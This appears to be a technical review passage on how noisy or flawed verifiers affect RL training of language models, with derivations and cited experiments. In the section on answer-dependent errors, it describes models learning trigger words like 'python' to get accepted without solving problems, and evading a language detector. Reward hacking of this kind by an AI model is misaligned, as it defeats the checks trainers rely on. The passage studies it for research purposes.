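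$$\mathbb{E}[\,\tilde r \mid x, y\,] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r(x,y) = \rho^+ + J\, r(x,y)$$

Substituting this into the policy-gradient formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\tilde r \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = \rho^+ \, \mathbb{E}[\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] + J \, \mathbb{E}[\,r \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] = J \, \nabla V$$

The first term vanishes because the score function averages to zero, so the expected update is $J$ times the true gradient. The derivation doesn't use the softmax or separate logits, so it holds for any differentiable policy, including a language model. If $J$ is positive, the alignment is 1 and the errors only shorten the expected step. If $J$ is negative, the expected update points opposite to the true gradient. Rad and colleagues find a similar boundary at $J = 0$ for whole runs.

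In the three-answer example, a verifier that accepted each wrong answer at random two thirds of the time would have the same error rates as the one that always accepts the first and never the second, but its inner product would be +0.0042 instead of −0.0018. An auditor who saw only the two error rates could not tell these verifiers apart, although plain gradient ascent improves the policy with the random verifier and makes it worse with the other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) similarly concludes from experiments on code generation that overall error rates do not fully describe the learning signal.

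El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the same scaling by $J$ for each prompt under Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With that division, the factor becomes

$$J \, \frac{\sigma}{\tilde \sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde \sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards on that prompt. This changes the length of each prompt's contribution but not its direction. The result covers the gradient before clipping, GRPO's cap on the gain from changes in probability. Plesner and colleagues show why clipping limits arguments that rely on simple scaling.

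### Error rates that differ between prompts

Verifiers are rarely equally reliable on every prompt. A checker that compares strings may handle whole numbers well and reject many correct fractions. If the error rates depend on the prompt but not on the answer, each prompt has its own $J(x)$, and the expected gradient becomes

$$\nabla \tilde V = \mathbb{E}_x[\,J(x)\, \nabla V_x\,]$$

where $V_x$ is the expected true reward on prompt $x$. The errors now change the weight of each prompt. If no two prompts share parameters, their gradients are perpendicular and the update still improves the true reward as long as every $J(x)$ is positive. The same is true if the parameters are shared but no two prompts pull in opposing directions.

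When prompts conflict, the new weights can turn the total gradient away from the true one. Suppose a model with two parameters is trained on two prompts whose true gradients are (3, 0) and (−2, 1), for a total of (1, 1). If $J$ is 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.9 on the second, the observed gradient is (−1.5, 0.9), and its cosine with the true gradient is −0.24. A small step then lowers the total true reward, even though the verifier is better than chance on both prompts. The step mostly follows the second prompt's gradient, which lowers the first prompt's reward by more than it raises the second's.

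Such conflicts occur in language models, as in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with labels A and B. Suk and Duan point out that even with a perfect verifier, one update direction can suit some prompts and not others, and a step that is safe for one group can be too long for another.

With GRPO, reward errors can change the relative weights of prompts even if the error rates are the same everywhere, because the ratio $\sigma / \tilde \sigma$ depends on how often the policy is right. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, the factor from El Mansouri and colleagues is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time and 0.31 for one that it answers correctly 2% of the time. Compared with GRPO with accurate rewards, the errors therefore reduce the harder prompt's weight more.

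### The test in a neural network

In a neural network, the test must take into account the parameters that answers share. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the score functions of answers $i$ and $j$, taken with respect to all of the network's parameters. The table of these numbers is called a *kernel*. For one prompt, substituting the policy-gradient formula for both gradients gives

$$g \cdot \tilde g = \sum_{i,j} p_i A_i \, K_{ij} \, p_j \tilde A_j$$

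When each answer has its own logit, this reduces to the sum with squared probabilities, because the kernel's other terms cancel when the advantages average to zero. When answers share parameters, the observed advantage of one answer also affects the true reward through every answer with a similar score function.

This can change whether an update raises the true reward, even when the verifier makes the same mistake. In this example, the verifier again wrongly accepts the first answer, and the logits come from feature vectors of length 1, as in the linear policies described earlier.

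| Features | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers perpendicular | −0.0018 | −0.06 |
| Second and third similar (0.8), first perpendicular to both | −0.0176 | −0.75 |
| First and third similar (0.8), second perpendicular to both | +0.0097 | +0.53 |

If the rejected second answer resembles the correct one, making it less likely also makes the correct answer less likely. If the wrongly accepted first answer resembles the correct one, rewarding it also makes the correct answer more likely, and plain gradient ascent raises accuracy.

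Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, give a version of this formula for GRPO. They consider the group of $G$ answers that the policy has sampled for one prompt. Let $A$ and $\tilde A$ now be the vectors of standardized advantages of these answers under the true and observed rewards, and let $K$ be the kernel of their score functions, each averaged over the answer's tokens. The alignment of the two gradients is

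$$\cos\theta = \frac{A^\top K \tilde A}{\sqrt{A^\top K A}\;\sqrt{\tilde A^\top K \tilde A}}$$

The formula assumes that the algorithm uses each batch for a single update to the policy that produced it, so clipping has no effect. It leaves out the KL penalty. It also assumes that no answer's score function is a linear combination of the others, which is likely to hold because a group has far fewer answers than the network has parameters. The formula no longer includes the answers' probabilities because more probable answers already appear more often in the sample.

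If the kernel scaled all directions equally, the alignment would equal the cosine between the two advantage vectors. In the earlier group of 16 answers with 4 right, rejecting one of the right answers gives a cosine of 0.83. For other kernels, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the alignment that depends on the *condition number* $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the kernel stretches vectors of advantages that sum to zero. Applying their bound to $-\tilde A$ also gives a lower bound. If $\kappa$ is 10, the alignment in the example is between 0.04 and 0.98. If $\kappa$ is above about 11, the bounds no longer rule out a negative alignment, so a single rejected answer could reverse the update. The advantages alone therefore can't show whether the update raises the true reward unless the kernel scales all directions fairly equally.

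Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two advantage vectors, $\|A - \tilde A\|$, identifies the harmful errors. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and treated the majority answer in each group as correct, which is often wrong. They supplied the true labels for 20% of the prompts, chosen either at random or where the gap was largest. Choosing by the gap raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 32.2% to 35.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 35.5% to 39.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (22.9% and 22.8%). These results come from whole training runs, so they only indirectly support the link between the gap and the direction of a single update.

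With many prompts, the kernel also connects answers to different questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known formula for the effect of an exact gradient step on any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$. With $N$ training prompts,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\big[\, \tilde r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) \,\big]$$

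An answer becomes more likely if the answers that the verifier rewards, on this prompt and all the others, tend to have similar score functions to it. If we multiply the rate of change of each correct answer's log-probability by the answer's probability, sum over the correct answers to each prompt, and average over prompts, we get $g \cdot \tilde g$.

Li and colleagues computed these terms exactly for a small transformer that multiplies single digits, a task with only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers to each. They varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of wrong answers the verifier accepted per prompt fixed. At the start of reinforcement learning, the other prompts' contribution to the growth of a prompt's accepted wrong answer was 6.6 when no two prompts shared one, and 12.2 when all 64 did. The starting models differed slightly, because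 the researchers had first trained each one to produce some of the wrong answers that its verifier would accept. Sharing doesn't always spread a mistake, because a prompt that rejects the answer can make it less likely on other prompts too. In addition, 13% of the kernel's entries linking the same wrong answer across prompts were negative, which reverses the effect. For a full-sized language model, nobody can list every answer, so estimating the alignment requires true labels for at least a sample of them.

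## Judging random reward errors

The simplest kind of reward error is additive noise. The observed reward is $\tilde r = r + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number drawn afresh for every answer. Suppose that on a given prompt the noise has the same mean $c$ for every answer, right or wrong. Then the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,(r + \varepsilon)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,] = \nabla V + c\; \mathbb{E}[\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\,] = \nabla V$$

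If the mean error is the same for every answer, it drops out of the average policy-gradient update for the same reason that a baseline does. This holds however much the errors vary around that mean, even if they vary more for some answers than for others. For example, if a company assigns each answer to a randomly chosen human rater, having some harsh raters and some generous ones doesn't change the average update. But if the harsh raters get all the long answers, the mean error depends on the answer, and the average update is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

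Noise with a constant mean still makes individual updates less reliable. It also shortens GRPO's steps, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If a quarter of the answers are right, accurate 0/1 rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises that to 0.66, so in large groups the expected step shrinks to about 65% of its noise-free length.

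A verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot make errors that average to zero for a given answer, because it can only score a right answer too low and a wrong one too high. Suppose a judge adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to the true reward, then rounds the result to 0 or 1. It rejects 16% of right answers and accepts 16% of wrong ones, so the mean error is −0.16 for right answers and +0.16 for wrong ones.

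### Flipped verdicts and the sign of J

An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. As shown earlier, such errors multiply the expected policy gradient by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. Rad and colleagues work out how this factor affects a policy over the course of GRPO training.

Take a single prompt with one right and one wrong answer, and let $q$ be the probability of the wrong one. One parameter, the log-odds $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, determines the policy. The score function with respect to $z$ is $1-q$ for the wrong answer and $-q$ for the right one. Averaging advantage times score over the two answers gives

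$$\frac{dz}{dt} = q(1-q)\,\big(\bar A_{\text{wrong}} - \bar A_{\text{right}}\big)$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage of each answer and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The verifier accepts the right answer with probability $1-\rho^-$ and the wrong one with probability $\rho^+$. Their average observed rewards therefore differ by $J$, and after GRPO's division their advantages differ by $J/\tilde\sigma$. Since $q$ changes at $q(1-q)$ times the rate of $z$,

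$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\; q^2 (1-q)^2$$

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \tilde V (1-\tilde V), \qquad \tilde V = 1 - \rho^- - J q$$

The derivation assumes small steps and groups large enough for the sample mean and standard deviation to match their expected values.

Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. The probability of a wrong answer, $q$, falls towards 0 if $J$ is positive and rises towards 1 if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the policy has no tendency to change, although sampling still moves it at random. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, because a tiny change in the error rates near $J = 0$ reverses the outcome. If $q$ starts at 1, it stays there, so a policy that never gives the right answer cannot learn it from any verifier.

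With several right and wrong answers, the total probability of the wrong ones follows the same equation with an extra positive factor, which depends on how concentrated the policy is within each set. The error rates still enter only through $J/\tilde\sigma$, which scales the movement of every answer equally. The policy therefore follows the same path under all verifiers with positive $J$, but at different speeds, and moves backwards along that path when $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude from this that noise changes the "rate" of learning and not its "fate".

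### How much slower training gets

By this equation, errors multiply the speed of learning by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, the same factor by which they shrink GRPO's expected gradient. If the verifier accepts 25% of incorrect answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, then $J = 0.5$.

| Probability of a wrong answer | Standard deviation, accurate rewards | Standard deviation, noisy rewards | Share of clean speed |
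|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

When the policy is nearly always right, accurate rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the update step. In the noisy run, false negatives keep the standard deviation above 0.43, so the step does not get this increase.

Rad and colleagues summarize the slowdown as a factor of $1/J$, which is right for Dr. GRPO but too optimistic for GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. At $J = 0.5$, that factor would mean about twice as many steps as with accurate rewards. Integrating the equation for GRPO gives 2.4 times as many steps to go from 50% to 90% accuracy, and nearly six times as many to go from 90% to 99%. Late in training, GRPO's probability of a wrong answer falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives, but only $1/t$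 if there are any.

### Training on code with flipped verdicts

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on its unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random, independently for each program. They used groups of 8 answers, with clipping and no KL penalty, and ran each condition five times for 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

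| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The directions of change match the prediction, and the model learned something even when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct programs. However, the collapse at $J = -0.1$ is much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that the policy gets worse at only about 7% of the speed at which accurate rewards improve it. Rad and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a deteriorating model writes longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to any answer it has to cut off, so longer answers would add false negatives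 that are not random.

At $J = 0.3$, false positives reduce the gain more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to their late-training rates, but those rates would make false positives less harmful, since false positives alone preserve the faster $1/t^2$ decline. The difference more likely arises at the start of training. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation gives 52% of the clean speed with false negatives alone and 23% with false positives alone. When most answers are wrong, false positives add far more variation to the rewards, so GRPO divides by a larger number. With groups of eight, the gap narrows to about 33% for false negatives and 27% for false positives, because a verifier that rejects most right answers often accepts nothing in a group. The observed gains were 40% of the clean gain with false negatives and 23% with false positives. This calculation treats every problem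 as equally hard, so the close match may be partly luck.

By the same equation, the order reverses once the policy answers correctly more than half of the time. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports this reversed order for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. Models of about this size can get well over half of GSM8K right after training, so the two results may not conflict. A developer deciding which error to reduce first should therefore check how often the policy already answers correctly.

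### Flipping whole questions or single answers

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped verdicts by question, so all four sampled answers to a selected question received the wrong verdict. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with accurate rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

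A flip rate of 40% means that $J$ is only 0.2, so the expected gradient is a fifth of its clean length. The small loss in accuracy is only weak evidence that the model learns well from such noisy verdicts, because most of the improvement on this test didn't require any information about correctness. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "we know that" without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before declining. The run with 40% flips peaked less than two points higher. Comparing peaks also favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates.

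But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, according to Gupta and Joshi. $J$ was still 0.4, so a positive $J$ evidently doesn't guarantee that a real run will improve. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning ability before reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that a Llama model behaved more like a Qwen model during reinforcement learning after more pretraining on mathematics, which supports the idea that earlier training matters.

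Lv and colleagues chose to flip the rewards for whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to do little more than slow training. Plesner and colleagues tested several patterns of flips on code generation, with equal rates of false positives and false negatives, and found that flipping single answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run when up to 15% of whole groups were flipped, but fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points when only 10% of single answers were flipped.

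GRPO's standardization may explain this. Flipping every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size, because the standard deviation stays the same. If this happens to 10% of groups, the expected update is 80% of its clean length at any level of accuracy. If 10% of individual verdicts are flipped instead, the expected update is still 80% of its clean length when half the answers are right, but it falls to 62% when 90% are right and 35% when 98% are.

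Single flips also create reward differences between equally correct answers. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right. Flipping the whole group leaves every advantage at zero. Flipping each verdict with probability 10% produces at least one rejection in 81% of such groups, and a lone rejected answer gets an advantage of −3.87. These updates have no preferred direction on average but add noise to training. PPO does not standardize rewards within the group. Flipping whole questions should be the harsher test for PPO, because the four errors cannot offset one another.

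Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips of the reward each time a prompt came up, so the errors could average out over repeated passes through the data. A wrong answer key repeats the same error on every pass. The errors of a learned judge also do not behave like random flips. When Plesner and colleagues used language models as verifiers, the best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

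Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended requests using reward models of different accuracy. In head-to-head comparisons, the win rate of the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model exceeded its loss rate by 4 percentage points against the policy trained with a 75% accurate model, and by 25 points against the one trained with a 65% accurate model. The less accurate reward models also gave scores closer to 0.5, so accuracy may not fully explain the difference.

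### The dispute over the end point

El Mansouri and colleagues study the same random errors and prove that they lead to a strictly worse final policy. Their analysis includes a KL penalty with strength $\beta$. At each iteration, the new policy maximizes the expected advantage minus this penalty. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by the exponential of its average advantage divided by $\beta$, and then rescales. Since the average advantages of right and wrong answers differ by $J/\tilde\sigma$, the accuracy $V$ on a prompt follows

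$$\log\frac{V_{k+1}}{1-V_{k+1}} = \log\frac{V_{\text{ref}}}{1-V_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma_k}$$

where $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's accuracy. (The full version adds a small constant under the square root in $\tilde\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) With accurate rewards, the last term is $1/(\beta\sigma_k)$. To compare the two, we can split the variance of the noisy rewards into its sources:

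$$\tilde\sigma^2 = J^2\sigma^2 + V\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-V)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)$$

The last two terms come from the errors, so $\tilde\sigma$ is greater than $J\sigma$, and $J/\tilde\sigma$ is smaller than $1/\sigma$. Accuracy is therefore lower after every iteration, and in the limit, than it would be with accurate rewards. It still stays above that of the reference as long as $J$ is positive.

The two theorems are consistent because noise weakens the effect of the rewards but not that of the penalty, so the policy settles closer to the reference. Without a penalty, a weakened reward signal eventually improves the policy as much as a strong one. Rad and colleagues also find that adding a KL penalty to their equation makes the policy settle at an intermediate accuracy that depends on $J$.

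The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time, and the verifier rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 25% of incorrect ones. With $\beta = 1$, accuracy settles at 74%, whereas accurate rewards would bring it close to 100%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by at least 100, and the difference in accuracy between noisy and accurate rewards is far too small to measure.

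El Mansouri and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ but still saw large losses. They trained five small models with Dr. GRPO for ten epochs, sampling five answers per prompt and flipping each verdict independently. The first two models in the table trained on GSM8K and the other three on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. The table gives final accuracies in percent, measured with the true reward.

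| False positives / false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.3 | 65.7 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 39.7 | 51.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 | 53.0 | – | – | – |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 | 50.2 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 24.9 |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 | 35.0 | – | – | – |

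Gupta and Joshi attribute the contrast with the milder results elsewhere to the setup's KL penalty, fixed training budget and lack of clipping. The penalty explains why the theorems differ, but the accuracy formula implies that it can explain little of these losses. For Dr. GRPO, the formula's last term becomes $J/\beta$, which is 10 even at $J = 0.1$. Adding 10 to the log-odds raises accuracy on a prompt from 1% under the reference to more than 99%. The formula assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each answer freely. A neural network may have to move further from the reference for the same gain, so the penalty could matter more in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish how much more.

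The fixed training budget explains the results under heavy noise better than those under light noise. Dr. GRPO follows the $1/J$ rule, so if the penalty is negligible, ten epochs at $J = 0.1$ are worth about one clean epoch. The noisy runs also seem to have still been improving. In a separate test with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Llama-3.2-1B had reached 51.3% after 50 steps, compared with 59.8% after ten epochs. Under light noise, ten epochs at $J = 0.8$ are worth eight clean ones, but Llama-3.2-1B scored 5.6 points below the clean run. A delay could explain that gap only if the clean run had gained all 5.6 points in its last two epochs.

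In the 50-step test, adding PPO's standard clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy runs by 5.7 to 6.8 points. The test had no run with accurate rewards, so clipping might have helped a clean run just as much. With clipping, lowering $J$ from 0.7 to 0.3 still reduced accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 9.5 without it.

With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2, although the expected gradient shrinks by the same factor for both. Neither the budget nor clipping explains such differences between models. The model family can't explain them either, because a Llama model was the robust one here, while in the experiments of Lv and colleagues a Llama model was the fragile one. El Mansouri and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of the variation may be chance. The extra variance of the updates may also contribute, because it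 can affect models differently even when their expected gradients shrink equally.

If noise only slows learning, more computing power might make up for it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by sampling more answers per prompt, and the gap in accuracy persisted with sharply diminishing returns. That is evidence against extra sampling as a remedy, but it isn't a clean test of the equation by Rad and colleagues. Extra samples make each step more accurate without making the expected step much longer, while the equation implies that more steps are needed. Rad and colleagues gave all their runs the same number of steps and leave the final accuracy open. A decisive test would train without a KL penalty and continue the noisy runs until they caught up with the clean ones or stopped improving.

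## Judging reward errors that depend on the answer

$J$ stays the same throughout training when errors are random, because the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but it can change when errors depend on what an answer contains. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts any answer containing a rare phrase, the false-positive rate is low at first and $J$ is close to 1. If the phrase spreads until every wrong answer contains it, the false-positive rate reaches 100% and $J$ falls to zero, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

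A false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can learn to produce the feature that causes it. This feature is the error's *trigger*.

### When a feature spreads

Let $m$ be the probability that the policy's answer to a prompt has a certain feature, and let $\tilde A_f$ be the average observed advantage of the answers that have it. Under the natural gradient, each answer's probability grows at the rate $p_i \tilde A_i$. Adding up these rates for all answers with the feature gives

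$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m\,\tilde A_f = m(1-m)\,\big(\tilde R_f - \tilde R_0\big)$$

where $\tilde R_f$ and $\tilde R_0$ are the average observed rewards of answers with and without the feature. The feature spreads whenever the verifier accepts answers that have it more often than answers that don't.

Under the ordinary gradient, a positive advantage is not enough. Suppose only one answer has the feature, and every answer has its own logit. By the rate equation for the ordinary gradient, the feature spreads only if

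$$m\,\tilde A_f > \sum_k p_k^2\,\tilde A_k$$

The left side, frequency times advantage, is how fast the logit of the answer with the feature rises. The right side is the average speed of all the logits, weighted by probability. A rare feature can therefore become less frequent even though the verifier always rewards it, because the logit of a more common accepted answer rises faster.

The table applies this condition to three cases. In each, the verifier accepts the one right answer and one wrong answer that has the feature. It rejects all the other wrong answers, which have a probability of 1% each. The last column gives the eventual winner under exact gradients and unlimited training.

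| Right answer | Wrong answer with the feature | False-positive rate | J | Frequency × advantage | Average speed of the logits | Feature at first | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.030 | Shrinks | Right answer |
| 20% | 10% | 12.5% | 0.88 | 0.070 | 0.033 | Grows | Right answer |
| 1% | 5% | 5.1% | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.002 | Grows | Wrong answer |

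The verifier in the last row has a lower error rate and a higher $J$ than the one in the middle row, but training fails only with the last row's verifier. The policy rarely solves this prompt, and it gives the wrong answer that the verifier accepts five times as often as the right one. Since both answers earn the same reward, the ordinary gradient keeps increasing that ratio. Under the natural gradient, the ratio would stay at five to one and accuracy would level off at one in six.

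A trigger that works only some of the time is weaker. If answers with the feature are always wrong and the verifier accepts them with probability $k$, then $\tilde R_f = k$. If the verifier makes no other errors, $\tilde R_0$ is the accuracy of the answers without the feature, so under the natural gradient the feature spreads only while that accuracy is below $k$.

The table treats one prompt in isolation. In a language model, the same trigger phrase can earn rewards on every prompt, while the right answer usually differs between prompts. Because prompts share the model's parameters, training can spread the trigger phrase more than any single right answer.

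### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added known errors to an accurate checker and trained two models against it. The models computed sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, generated by the Reasoning Gym library. Each run lasted up to 500 steps of a GRPO variant, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. Because no question was repeated, the policy could exploit an error only by learning the rule behind it.

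The table gives the share of 500 test questions that each model answered correctly on a single attempt. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% when sampled the same way as in training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
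| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe the results as delays, plateaus and collapses. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends close to that of the clean run. This happened with random errors and with false negatives that depended on formatting, although OLMo with half of its right answers rejected still ended 13.5 points behind. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early, as it did with the 10% tolerance and with "Certainly". In a collapse, accuracy falls, as it did with "python". For Qwen, accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while accepting every answer that contained "python" lowered it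 by 85.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned different behaviors along with them, and the observed reward made both behaviors more common. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly solved the problem correctly. With "python", it skipped the arithmetic and wrote something resembling a program, followed by an arbitrary number as the program's output.

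To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, under the true reward, of the answers that contain it. They trained OLMo on 51 three-word triggers, in a separate run for each. Four examples show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
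| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to plateaus. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage became even rarer and did little harm, even though the checker always rewarded them. This is consistent with the condition for the ordinary gradient, because the probability of right answers can grow faster than that of a rare trigger. However, the experiment used only one run per phrase, so it can't establish how common a trigger must be to become dangerous.

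Lowering the checker's error rate can even reduce the model's final accuracy. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

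Making the trigger unreliable helped. When "python" worked only 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost as good as with an accurate checker. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen at first moved toward collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage uses the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. The observed advantage does depend on this. Answers containing "python" were nearly always wrong, so a trigger that works half the time gets them rewarded only about half the time, which is less often than ordinary answers once more than half of those are right.

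A policy must also be able to find the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose much as it did with an accurate checker.

When false negatives depend on a feature of the answer, the policy can learn to avoid that feature. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

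The main outcomes were the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the experiments cover only one arithmetic task with simple, artificial errors, and a real verifier may have several faults that interact.

### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Unlike a trigger word, an error in the answer key rewards an answer specific to one question. If the key lists a wrong answer, the checker rejects every right answer to that question, so the false-negative rate is 100% and $J$ equals minus the false-positive rate. $J$ is therefore negative if the policy ever gives the listed answer, and training reinforces the mistake. If the policy never gives it, $J$ is zero and the question provides no signal about correctness.

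In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems, replacing some labels with wrong ones. The wrong labels were either strings the model was unlikely to produce, which they call *inactive*, or wrong answers it had just given, which they call *active*. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. Accuracy before training was 24.8%.

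| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active labels did more harm at every rate, as the theory predicts. The gap was 6.3 points at 10%, less than 2 points in the three middle rows, and 14.5 points at 90%, where active labels left the model worse than before training. Shared parameters limit the damage at lower rates. Yang and colleagues found that with half the labels wrong, accuracy on the mislabeled questions at first rose about as fast as on the others, because what the model learned from correct labels carried over to them.

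*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenges earlier evidence that wrong labels do little harm. Shao and colleagues had reported that training only on wrong labels came within 5% of the accuracy from training on clean labels on MATH-500. The labels were supposed to be wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but when Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of them, 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had not matched an equivalent form. With help from GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, Zhu and Kang excluded 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems.

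They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels. The average shortfall against clean training grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50%, five variants of GRPO, some designed to cope with noise, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels. Training entirely on wrong labels was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.

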